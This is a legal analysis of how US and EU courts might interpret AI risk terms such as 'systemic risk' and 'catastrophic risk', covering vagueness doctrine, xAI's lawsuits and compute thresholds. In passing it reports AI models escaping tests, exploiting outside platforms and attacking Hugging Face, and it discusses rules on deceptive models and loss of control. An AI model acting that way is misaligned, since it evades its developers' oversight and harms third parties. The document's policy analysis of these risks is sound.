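EU judges will probably read "systemic risk" as a risk that advanced AI capabilities create or substantially increase, and that could harm a significant part of the Union's population or economy. It is fairly certain that they will not require contagion between companies. This prediction relies on one judgment that is under appeal, but the wording and recitals of the AI Act independently support it. A frontier model with few users can almost certainly qualify. It is much less certain whether a less capable model can qualify through its reach alone, and the Court of Justice could rule either way.

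If an American AI statute used "systemic risk" without defining it, a developer would argue that the phrase is a term of art from finance. American courts presume that a legislature that borrows a technical term also borrows its established meaning, and a corpus search would probably find the phrase mostly in writing about banks. The developer could then argue that its model poses no systemic risk unless the model's failure would spread through the financial system.

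A court would very probably reject a reading of "systemic risk" limited to finance. The technical meaning in *Corning* came from the industry that the law regulated, whereas the financial meaning of "systemic risk" comes from a different industry. The statute's other provisions would also almost certainly mention dangers such as weapons or cyberattacks, which would make a purely financial meaning implausible.

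A court would find it harder to dismiss the idea that the harm must spread, because that is also part of the ordinary meaning of "systemic". A systemic infection affects the whole body, and a systemic problem runs through an entire organisation. An American court would therefore probably require serious harm that could spread through a system many people depend on, such as a power grid, a hospital network or a payment system. This prediction is only moderately firm, because a legislature that took the phrase from the EU AI Act, and said so in its committee reports, would give judges in California or New York a good reason to follow the European meaning.

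Model B would probably qualify on the American reading, because so many businesses depend on it and an undefined term would not require any particular level of capability. Model A would qualify if its virus could spread through the population. If it could help only with a poison that killed 60 people in one building, an American court would probably call the risk catastrophic but not systemic. Under the EU Act, Model A's developer would have the duties that come with systemic risk in either case, because the Act would already have classified the model by its capabilities.

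## When a risk term is too vague to enforce

An American judge who cannot find workable limits for a risk term may refuse to enforce it. The Constitution forbids the government to take anyone's liberty or property without due process of law. Courts have long held that a very vague law violates this rule, and they call such a law "void for vagueness". The EU's principle of legal certainty serves a similar purpose. Companies have already argued that AI laws in California and Colorado are too vague.

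### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

In April 1969 about 200 people marched outside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, to protest its treatment of Black students. Police arrested Richard Grayned, one of the marchers, and a court fined him under an ordinance against wilfully making noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session.

In his appeal, *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court set out two tests for vagueness. A law is too vague if a person of ordinary intelligence has no reasonable opportunity to know what it prohibits. It is also too vague if it gives police, judges and juries so little guidance that they can decide cases by personal preference.

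Grayned lost his vagueness challenge. The Court expected Illinois judges to apply the ordinance only to noise that disrupted school activities or was about to, and it said that nobody can expect mathematical certainty from words. Almost every statute has borderline cases, so a term can be vague in the ordinary sense without making the statute void.

How much vagueness a court will tolerate depends on the kind of law. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop that sold pipes and rolling papers challenged an Illinois village's rule requiring a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The shop lost. The Supreme Court explained that judges are more lenient with economic regulation, because businesses can study the law in advance and ask the authorities what it means. Judges are also more lenient when the penalty is civil, and stricter when a law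 could discourage people from speaking.

California's SB 53 regulates businesses and carries only civil penalties, and the large developers that face them can easily afford legal advice. But the Act mostly requires speech, since developers have to publish frameworks, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, so a developer would ask for the stricter test.

Courts would probably treat much of that speech as commercial, which has weaker protection. A disclosure requirement's chance of surviving a challenge can vary widely depending on how a judge classifies it, according to Lawfare. SB 53 also requires companies to give their opinion of a danger, which is harder to defend than a requirement to report facts. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, temporarily blocked the state from requiring companies to report climate-related financial risk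 but let it require reports of their own emissions, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

### Facial and as-applied challenges

A company can challenge a law "on its face", arguing that the state should not be able to enforce the provision against anybody, or "as applied", arguing only that the law gave too little notice in its own case. In *Hoffman Estates* the Court said that a facial challenge to an economic rule fails unless the rule is vague in all its applications. The Court has since retreated from that position, but a company whose conduct plainly falls within a law still can't avoid enforcement by pointing to harder cases. For example, if a developer's model had guided the makers of a nerve gas that killed 60 people, the developer could not win by arguing that it is unclear whether a broken wrist is a "serious injury".

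The best example of a successful as-applied challenge is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012). For years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had mostly tolerated a single swear word or a moment of nudity on television. In 2004 it tightened its policy and applied it to programmes that had already aired, including an episode of *NYPD Blue* for which it fined ABC and its affiliates about $1.24 million. The Supreme Court threw out the sanctions because the broadcasters did not have fair notice of the new policy. It did not decide whether the policy itself was too vague.

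*Fox* would help OpenAI if California ever sought to penalize it for not reporting the July attack on Hugging Face. The state official who told legislators in August that no report was due spoke too late for OpenAI to have relied on him. But the company could fairly argue that it couldn't have been expected to know in July that a report was due, since the state's own expert still thought otherwise in August.

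### Knowledge requirements and narrowing readings

A law is less likely to trap an innocent person if it punishes only those who knew what they were doing. This helped the village in *Hoffman Estates*, because a shop that "marketed" a pipe for drug use must have done so intentionally. SB 53 has no general knowledge requirement, only the good-faith exception for statements and the requirement that a risk be foreseeable.

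Judges can also save a vague law by reading it narrowly. Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, was convicted of conspiring to deprive others of "the intangible right of honest services", a phrase that could cover almost any disloyalty at work. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited the phrase to bribes and kickbacks. Three justices objected that the Court was writing a new law.

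A federal judge has less freedom than a state judge to narrow a state statute, because only the state's courts have the final say on what it means. She can adopt a narrow reading if the text readily supports it, and a federal appeals court can ask the California Supreme Court for an answer. SB 53 would probably have its best chance of being upheld in state court, where the same judge could narrow a phrase and then uphold it.

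### *Johnson* and the typical crime

Two recent Supreme Court decisions struck down laws because they described risk too vaguely. In one, Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing firearms, which his criminal record made illegal. The usual maximum sentence was ten years, but the Armed Career Criminal Act set a minimum of fifteen for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". One part of the Act's definition, known as the residual clause, covered any crime that "involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Prosecutors said it covered one of Johnson's earlier offences, possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

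In *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Court held the clause void. Justice Scalia's opinion identified two uncertainties that were fatal in combination:

1. Under the Court's earlier decisions, a judge had to ignore what the defendant had actually done and imagine the "ordinary case" of his crime. Nobody knew how to do that. Scalia asked whether the ordinary witness-tamperer offers a bribe or threatens violence.
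2. The judge then had to decide whether the imagined crime was risky enough. The statute gave burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives as examples, and these differ so much in danger that they hardly help.

Scalia also relied on the Court's own failure to find a consistent method for explaining the clause in four earlier cases, which were about attempted burglary, drunk driving, failure to report to prison and fleeing from the police.

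The government warned that dozens of other laws use phrases such as "substantial risk" and were now in danger. Scalia answered that almost all of them apply to what a particular person did on a particular occasion, and that the Court did not doubt such laws are generally valid. Justice Alito, the only dissenter, wanted to save the residual clause by applying it to the defendant's real conduct too. The majority thought the text did not allow this because it referred to convictions.

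*Johnson* also made facial challenges easier. The government had argued that the clause could not be void because some crimes obviously qualified. Scalia replied that the Court had once struck down a ban on "unreasonable" grocery prices, even though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would clearly have violated it.

### *Dimaya* and civil cases

The government tried to deport James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident from the Philippines, for a "crime of violence" after he was twice convicted of burglary in California. It relied on the half of the term's definition covering any felony that "by its nature" involves a substantial risk of physical force.

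The Court struck this wording down five to four in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018). Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that it had both of the faults in *Johnson*, because it made judges imagine a typical crime and left the required amount of risk uncertain. She repeated that "substantial risk" is not a problem by itself, but said it became one when judges had to apply it to an imagined crime.

Deportation is a civil matter, so the justices had to decide how strictly to review the law for vagueness. Kagan and three others applied the criminal standard because deportation is so severe. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who supplied the fifth vote, saw no good reason to treat civil laws more leniently in general, and pointed out that many civil penalties are now harsher than criminal ones. A developer facing $1 million per violation would certainly quote his opinion, but no other justice joined it.

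### Where "catastrophic risk" falls

SB 53's definition concerns a developer's real model but usually a predicted incident, so it has something in common with both kinds of law.

| | Residual clause in *Johnson* | New York's crime of reckless endangerment | "Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge examines | An imagined typical crime | What the defendant did | What the developer did with its model |
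| Harm risked | Physical injury | Serious physical injury | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property loss |
| Amount of risk | "Serious potential" | "Substantial" | "Foreseeable and material" |
| Must the harm happen? | No | No | No |

The developer would say that SB 53 repeats both faults. To estimate the risk, a company has to imagine who might misuse its model, how skilled they would be and which safeguards they would defeat. Courts had crime statistics for burglary, but no AI system has caused an incident large enough to meet the Act's definition. Two competent teams could study the same model and reach estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred. The company then has to decide whether its estimate is "material", and the Act doesn't specify how large a risk must be to qualify.

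The state would answer that every law about risk requires a prediction. A man who fires a rifle across a crowded car park and hits nobody can still be guilty of reckless endangerment, and the jury has to imagine the injury he might have caused. The problem in *Johnson* was that the judge could not look at the facts. In an SB 53 case, both sides could test the model, call experts and read the developer's internal warnings.

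The gap between the two teams' estimates does little to show that the statute is vague. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court explained that a law is vague when it is unclear which fact must be proved, not when that fact is hard to prove. The probability that a model will help someone make a pathogen is hard to measure, but it is clear what has to be measured. The developer can still object to the word "material", but courts have applied that word to uncertain events in securities law for decades.

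The state has a much better argument. It would weaken if California asked a court to judge frontier models as a class, because that would resemble judging the risk of an imagined typical crime. California would be doing this if, for example, it argued that any model trained with more than 10^26 operations carries a catastrophic risk whatever its own tests show.

### "Materially detrimental" to a child

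The most dangerous precedent for SB 53 comes from a more recent challenge to another California law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. The Act forbids online businesses from using a child's personal information in a way they know, or have reason to know, is "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. Other provisions allow certain practices only if the business has a compelling reason to think they are in "the best interests of children". NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, challenged the Act before it took effect.

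On 12 March, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit kept both sets of provisions on hold because they were probably too vague. Judge Milan Smith explained that the state's examples, such as helping an abuser find a child, were extreme. The Act contained no guidance on "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings". It also referred to "a child", so a company with millions of young users might be liable for a single child's reaction.

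The provisions failed even though the penalties were civil, no more than $7,500 per child, and the text included the words "reason to know". A knowledge requirement helps only if it is clear what must be known, and the Act did not describe the harm that a business had to know it was causing.

Smith's treatment of "best interests" should worry California more. The state argued that family courts have used the phrase for years. Smith replied that those courts apply it to one child, with a full record of that child's circumstances, while the Act required a business to judge in advance what was good for children in general. A developer could make the same argument against borrowing "material" from securities law, because investors' lawyers argue about one merger on known facts, while SB 53 requires a developer to make a forecast about everyone who might ever use its model.

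That argument is good but would probably fail. The children's law relied on the word "material" alone to separate serious harms from trivial ones. SB 53 separates them with numerical thresholds and a closed list of conduct, so a court would not have to decide whether hurt feelings count.

The decision also shows why companies like vagueness claims. NetChoice lost its broader free-speech attacks for the time being because it had not compiled a record of all the businesses and activities the law covered. The panel ruled on vagueness without requiring such a record.

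### xAI's three lawsuits

Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged AI laws in three states. None of the cases has produced a final ruling on vagueness.

xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train their models. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that developers can't tell which systems and datasets the law covers or how much detail to give, so they will disclose too much in order to be safe. It also claims the law would destroy xAI's trade secrets and compel the company to speak.

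Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his order. He accepted that "high-level summary" was not perfectly clear by itself, but the law followed it with a list of twelve topics, which did not have to be complete. xAI objected that the law left "dataset" undefined, and Bernal observed that the company used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint. He also treated the challenge as applied to xAI, although its motion attacked the law on its face as well, so xAI could not rely on questions about licensed systems that it had not said it used.

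The order is preliminary, and Bernal left open whether evidence about industry usage might change his mind. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

Bernal's point about "dataset" would be an even bigger problem for a developer challenging SB 53, because a company that has written dozens of pages on how it manages catastrophic risk will have trouble persuading a judge that it doesn't understand the term. xAI's own motion cites the frontier AI framework that the company published on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's framework defines loss of control.

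In *X.AI v. Weiser*, filed on 9 April 2026, xAI challenged a 2024 Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about loans, jobs and similar matters. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* quotes the complaint as saying the law "fails to adequately define" terms including "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination". xAI also objected to the term "reasonable care", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

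Some of these complaints are stronger than others. "Reasonable care" is the basic standard of negligence law, and a court would be very unlikely to hold it void. The law did define "algorithmic discrimination", so xAI had to show that the definition was inadequate. "Historical discrimination" was the phrase most open to challenge. The text enacted by the Colorado General Assembly (2024) uses it in an exemption for systems that widen a pool of applicants to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". A business could not easily tell which groups or periods that covered, though this vagueness hurts only those who want to use the exemption.

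The Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side on 24 April. In its announcement (Justice Department, 2026), it alleges that the law denied people equal protection by making companies prevent unintended disparities while permitting some discrimination in favour of diversity. The announcement does not mention vagueness.

The court stayed the case that month. Colorado repealed and replaced the law on 14 May, before it had taken effect, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The replacement is narrower and applies from 1 January 2027. xAI does not have to file its motion for an injunction until the state has issued final rules, which were still in draft in late October. A ruling on the three original phrases is now unlikely.

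The state's Attorney General has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise is undefined and not binding. He is right that it would not help the state much in court. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a free-speech case, the Supreme Court said it would not uphold an unconstitutional law just because the government promised to use it responsibly.

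xAI's third case, against Minnesota, seems not to involve vagueness at all. Minnesota banned technology that produces realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only free-speech claims. The judge refused an injunction on 4 September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's signature to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He found "without hesitation" that the balance of equities favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win in the end. xAI has appealed.

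That ruling still matters for SB 53, because a developer seeking an emergency order against it now would have to explain why it waited eleven months. A company that wants to block New York's RAISE Act before it takes effect in January has very little time left.

### Lenity and civil penalties

A company that can't get a risk term struck down may still ask the court to read the term in its favour. Under the rule of lenity, judges interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. Federal judges disagree about how ambiguous the law must be, and many apply the rule only after every other method of interpretation has failed.

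Lenity is a rule of criminal law, but an older and looser rule says that courts should read all penalty laws strictly against the government. Alexandru Bittner, a businessman with dozens of foreign bank accounts, failed to file five annual reports about them on time. The law set a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The government counted a violation for every account on every late report, 272 in all, and demanded $2.72 million. In *Bittner v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court counted five violations, one per report, which limited the penalty to $50,000. Gorsuch's opinion relied mainly on the text. He also cited the rule of strict reading, but only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined that part.

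If a developer left out a promised safeguard for 60 days, *Bittner* would give a federal court some reason to count one violation of SB 53 instead of 60.

A California court would have less reason to read SB 53 strictly. In *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), about lead in tap water, the California Supreme Court read a law with civil penalties broadly because its purpose was to protect the public. SB 53 has a similar purpose and directs courts to construe it liberally. Arguing for a strict reading might help a developer on how to count violations, which the text does not specify, but it very probably would not help on what "catastrophic risk" means. New York courts have traditionally been more willing to read civil penalties strictly, so the argument would have somewhat more force under the RAISE Act.

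### The chances of success

A facial challenge to the term "catastrophic risk" would very probably fail under either state's law. A reasonable estimate is a one-in-ten chance of success, most of which comes from *NetChoice* and the possibility that judges will apply the stricter test for speech. *NetChoice* binds federal trial judges in California but not the state's own courts or any court in New York.

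Courts are more likely to find smaller phrases too vague to enforce. The most vulnerable is "materially increased catastrophic risk" in SB 53's rule on deceptive models. It gives no baseline for measuring the increase, and it adds a second uncertain amount to the one already in "catastrophic risk". A developer penalised for failing to report a borderline case of deception might have a one-in-three chance of defeating the penalty by arguing that the law didn't give fair notice. New York's provision on loss of control, with its apparently circular reference to catastrophic risk, is about as vulnerable. But the Department of Financial Services can clarify it by rule before anyone is penalised, and a clear rule would remove most of the objection.

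If a court struck one phrase from SB 53, the rest of the Act would normally stay in force. California courts remove an invalid provision if the rest still makes sense without it and the legislature would have preferred the remainder to no law at all. SB 53 could work without its deception clause, but its main duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, so it could not work without that definition. A judge who understood this would have a strong reason to interpret the definition in a way that kept it valid.

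## Whether drafters should define risk terms technically

Legislators could prevent many of these disputes by writing their definitions differently. They can define a risk term technically, using measurements and engineering concepts, or use ordinary words and let judges work out the limits. SB 53 does both, specifying numbers of computing operations and victims but leaving "meaningful human oversight" to its ordinary meaning.

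### Arguments for technical definitions

The usual argument for technical definitions starts with notice. A developer whose model used 8 × 10^25 operations knows that the model isn't a frontier model under SB 53, but can't be nearly as sure whether a risk is "material". Weitzel says in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of AI laws around the world, that numeric definitions give developers the clearest rule. But an exact number doesn't help a developer whose case depends on another part of the definition. The 51 warehouse workers with broken wrists clearly exceed the threshold of 50 people, but the parties would still argue over whether a broken wrist is a "serious injury".

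Non-engineers also need notice of what a risk term means, including employees deciding whether to warn the state and officials deciding whether a report was due. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, conclude that a good definition has to make sense to non-specialists and still match the way engineers use the words.

Supporters also expect technical definitions to make rulings more predictable. Definitions that rely on counting, or on terms experts agree on, such as "floating-point operations", do this, but technical language in general does it less reliably. The machinegun definition in *Cargill* named a part of the gun and what it does, and the justices still split six to three over what the definition meant.

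The last argument for precise definitions is that they leave less to the personal views of judges. They do, but when a legal duty depends on a test result, they give influence to the engineers who design and run the test, many of whom work for the developer. A company can also plan around a number, for example by stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to stay below a threshold of 10^26.

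### Arguments for ordinary words

Ordinary words usually last longer than technical definitions. Weitzel gives the example of a law against abusive images that defines AI as generative adversarial networks, a common way to make images in 2018. By 2024 most image generators used diffusion models, which that law would not cover. A law about "images made by AI" would cover both.

The same breadth makes such words vague. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) says a legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. He judged that existing definitions of AI clearly met only the flexibility requirement. Some decades-old definitions still fitted new systems, partly because they excluded so little.

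Ordinary words can also cover harms that drafters didn't foresee. SB 53's closed list leaves out the 300 deaths at the water plant, although almost anyone would call them a catastrophe. A broader phrase would cover them, but a court might refuse to enforce it, as the Ninth Circuit's decision on "materially detrimental" shows.

The argument from public understanding is the weakest of the three. Most of the public will never read the statute, and Tobia and colleagues found that people often expect words in a law to have a technical legal meaning. Voters and journalists can discuss "loss of control" more easily than a formula, but they can also misunderstand familiar words, for example by taking "casualties" to mean only deaths.

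### The cost of rules and standards

The legal economist Louis Kaplow offered a way to choose between precise and open wording in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Under a rule, such as a speed limit, lawmakers decide what the law requires before anyone acts. Under a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a judge decides afterwards. Rules take more work to write because lawmakers have to research the subject first, but standards take more work to apply because judges, companies and their lawyers have to figure out what they require each time.

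total cost = cost of writing + (number of uses × cost per use)

Suppose a rule costs $5 million to write and $10,000 per use, and a standard costs $500,000 to write and $100,000 per use. (These figures are invented.) The rule saves $90,000 per use, so it recovers its extra $4.5 million after 50 uses. But if the cases vary so much that the rule's errors cost an average of $90,000 or more per use, the rule never becomes cheaper than the standard.

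Catastrophes are rare and differ greatly from one another, so on Kaplow's analysis a legislature should normally describe them with a standard. A rule written for pathogens would help little against a group of runaway AI agents.

That conclusion needs qualifying because Kaplow counted every occasion on which a law governs someone's conduct, including those that never reach a court. A developer applies the definition of catastrophic risk whenever it assesses a new model, and an employee applies it when deciding whether to speak up. Some of the events are also becoming common. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A precise rule on when to report an escape could therefore be worth writing now, even though a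 precise rule on what makes an event catastrophic probably isn't.

Rarity is also a problem for standards. Kaplow noted that a standard becomes more like a rule as judges decide cases and later judges follow them. With hardly any cases, it may stay vague for decades. An agency could partly make up for the missing precedents by publishing its reasons for treating incidents as reportable or not.

Whether to define risk terms technically also depends on timing. Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by requiring companies to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. Under that approach, a legislature would begin with a standard and write rules once it had seen enough reports.

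### What a compute threshold misses

Compute thresholds are a good test of the technical approach because they are about as precise as a legal term can be. An operation is one basic arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. For most language models, engineers estimate the total for the initial training run as follows:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

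Training a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers it learns) on 30 trillion tokens (the pieces of text it learns from) would take about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under SB 53's threshold of 10^26. But SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If these added 2 × 10^25 operations, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the Act would cover the model. So even this technical term can lead to a dispute about evidence, and the developer holds the records.

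More seriously, computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the company as saying that many used "considerably less" and adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply points out that the largest models may still have used more.

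Under SB 53, a company needs only one model above the threshold to be a frontier developer, so Anthropic could still have to publish a framework. But the main definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models, and most of that year's Claude models would fall outside it. The whistleblower rules cover foundation models of any size. The law could therefore protect an Anthropic engineer who warned about a catastrophic risk that the company had no duty to assess.

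According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blames the threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The threshold can be only part of the explanation, because the attack injured nobody and SB 53's provision on loss of control requires an injury.

Earlier thresholds became outdated quickly as well. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Weitzel notes that less than four months after legislators finished the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that outperformed several leading ones and that, according to the company, had cost about $5.5 million. Some observers doubted the figure, which shows how hard a cost threshold would be to verify. Weitzel also describes OpenAI's o1, which improved mainly by using more computation after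 the user asked a question. A threshold based on training alone can miss that kind of progress.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect his own company more than most, because he thinks it trains more efficiently than its rivals. If the computing needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of progress.

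A legislature could measure something closer to ability than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so a statute that replaced compute with loss would still rely on an imperfect proxy.

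Compute thresholds are still useful. SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds confine it to a handful of companies, as Brookings notes, and they take little effort to apply. But a threshold works much better for deciding which companies have to file paperwork than for deciding which risks are catastrophic. SB 53 uses 10^26 operations as the cutoff for both, and a court could not treat a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations as meeting it, even if the model posed the same risks.

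### Why a sundial might count as AI

The opposite mistake is a definition so broad that it excludes almost nothing. Weitzel coded the elements of the definitions in 100 AI policies from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would cover a sundial or a pocket calculator. Of the policies, 32 had no definition, 54 mentioned autonomy or decision-making, and 17 named a specific technique.

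A sundial qualifies as AI under many laws because they define AI as a machine that infers outputs from inputs. Its input is sunlight and its output is the time. Weitzel argues that if inference requires conscious thought, no machine is known to do it, and if it doesn't, a sundial does it too.

A recital in the EU AI Act is meant to avoid this by stating that inference goes beyond "basic data processing". Weitzel responds with a result by the mathematician Alan Turing, who showed that a very simple machine can carry out any computation that any computer can. The machine only reads a symbol on a tape, changes it, moves one space and follows a table of rules. On this view, even the most advanced language model is doing basic data processing, repeated an enormous number of times.

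An unclear definition of artificial intelligence could logically cover a sundial, but no judge would fine the sundial's owner. Judges can use the ordinary meaning of "artificial intelligence" to limit the definition, and they can tell AI from simpler things even if both are made of the same basic parts. The main cost would fall on companies with borderline products, such as spelling checkers, which would have to pay lawyers to confirm that the statute doesn't cover their products.

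The survey is also weaker evidence against ordinary words than it first appears, because ordinary speakers don't call a sundial AI. The definitions that include it use abstract, technical-sounding words such as "infers" and "outputs", which drafters kept general in the hope of covering future systems. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents. They traced most legal definitions to the OECD's, whose wording and ambiguities later drafters copied.

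SB 53 also contains a version of the OECD wording, but the breadth of that wording does no harm there because the statute's threshold of 10^26 operations excludes simple devices that the wording might otherwise cover. A broad description and a numeric threshold can each make up for a fault in the other.

Sun and colleagues also distinguish a conceptual definition, which explains what a thing is, from an operational one, which people can use to classify real examples. Their operational definition of a model is its trained parameters and architecture. A system is the model plus other components, such as an interface. The difference between a model and a system could matter under SB 53, which regulates frontier models. If a customer connects a model to software that lets it send payments, and a fault in that software causes a huge theft, the developer would argue that the system, rather than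 the model, committed the theft.

Weitzel advises drafters to decide whether it would be worse for a definition to cover too much or too little. He would define autonomous weapons broadly, because the main danger is that developers engineer around the law, and telemarketing narrowly, because a few unwanted calls matter less than burdening every app developer. For AI risk, the choice depends on what the law does with the term. An overly broad definition would create some extra paperwork if it triggers only a report, but it could take a useful product off the market if it lets the state shut down a model.

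### Eight drafting devices

Drafters have several options between a formula and a bare phrase such as "catastrophic risk".

| Device | Law that uses it | Main weakness in court |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric threshold | SB 53: more than 50 people | A court has to exclude an event with exactly 50 victims |
| Closed list | SB 53: three kinds of conduct | A court cannot add a danger the drafters forgot |
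| List with a catch-all | Armed Career Criminal Act | The examples may not show where the catch-all ends |
| Presumption plus designation | EU AI Act, Article 51 | A company can attack the evidence for its own designation |
| Delegated rulemaking | RAISE Act as amended | The agency cannot contradict the statute |
| Incorporated standard | EU AI Act's rules on high-risk products | The meaning can change when an outside body revises its text |
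| Worked examples | UK Consumer Credit Act 1974 | An example can conflict with the main definition |
| Findings and purpose clause | SB 53 | They can resolve a doubt but not override clear words |

In 2015, the Supreme Court struck down the catch-all clause in the Armed Career Criminal Act. A drafter who wants a safer catch-all should state how unlisted cases must resemble the listed ones, as SB 1047 did by requiring comparable severity.

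A statute can address the main fault of a compute threshold by treating the threshold as a presumption and letting the regulator designate dangerous models that fall below it. The threshold would still settle easy cases. If SB 53 had included this power, California could have designated a highly capable Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. But the state would have to defend its evidence about each designated model in court, as the regulators who designated MetLife did.

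Incorporating an outside standard saves drafting effort but can force readers to trace a definition through several other documents. Weitzel gives the example of the EU AI Act, whose definition of high-risk systems includes AI that is a safety component of marine equipment. Another EU law defines marine equipment by reference to the latest versions of international shipping conventions, so a software company would need a maritime lawyer to be sure of its duties. In the United States, a company might also object that the legislature had unlawfully delegated its power. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court rejected that objection to a proposed ordinance that tied firefighters' pay in Alhambra to average pay in Los Angeles, reasoning that the voters would be making the basic policy choice themselves. A California law that adopted a recognised test for dangerous biological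 knowledge would have a good chance of surviving the same objection.

AI statutes use too few worked examples. Britain's Consumer Credit Act has a schedule of examples showing how its terms apply to particular loans. Under the Act, the examples are not exhaustive, and the main text prevails over any example that conflicts with it. California could settle the case of the broken wrists with one sentence stating whether a fracture that heals in a cast is a serious injury. A second example could show whether attacks on a thousand firms through one flaw are a single incident. Examples are easy to write, and they help people who would struggle with an abstract definition understand what the law covers.

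### Who keeps the definition up to date

To address opponents' concerns, lawmakers dropped the Attorney General's power to change which developers SB 53 covers, according to the California Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis. Yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology replaced that power, and the first are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

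Opponents reasonably argued that because the Attorney General enforces the Act, giving that official the power to widen it would mean letting them choose whom to sue. But the process adopted instead is slow. Suppose a new training method makes the threshold obsolete in March 2027. The Department reports this in January 2028, the legislature passes a bill that autumn, and the bill takes effect in January 2029. If the computing needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, it would have fallen more than sevenfold by then. The legislature can act faster through an urgency statute, but that needs a two-thirds vote.

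California could have given the power to an agency that doesn't bring the cases, as New York did with its Department of Financial Services. It could also have let the agency lower the threshold only within limits fixed by the legislature, for example to no less than 10^25.

### The 2026 proposals to change SB 53

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI suggested defining as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

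That definition is fairly precise and would suit an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it would fit other dangers badly. The word "and" requires both a break-in and a threat to confidential information, so it might not cover a model that broke into a water plant and stopped the pumps without copying any data. It would also miss a model that escaped its developer's control without attacking a third party. OpenAI seems to have based the wording on the incident it had just experienced, which is a common way for a technical definition to become too narrow.

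Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI software company, who warned that the extra costs could become a regulatory "moat" protecting established companies. The revenue threshold partly addresses this concern. The California Assembly committee added it in July 2025, at $100 million a year, to spare smaller startups, and lawmakers later raised it to $500 million. A legislature that lowers the computing threshold can still limit the most expensive duties to companies above the revenue threshold.

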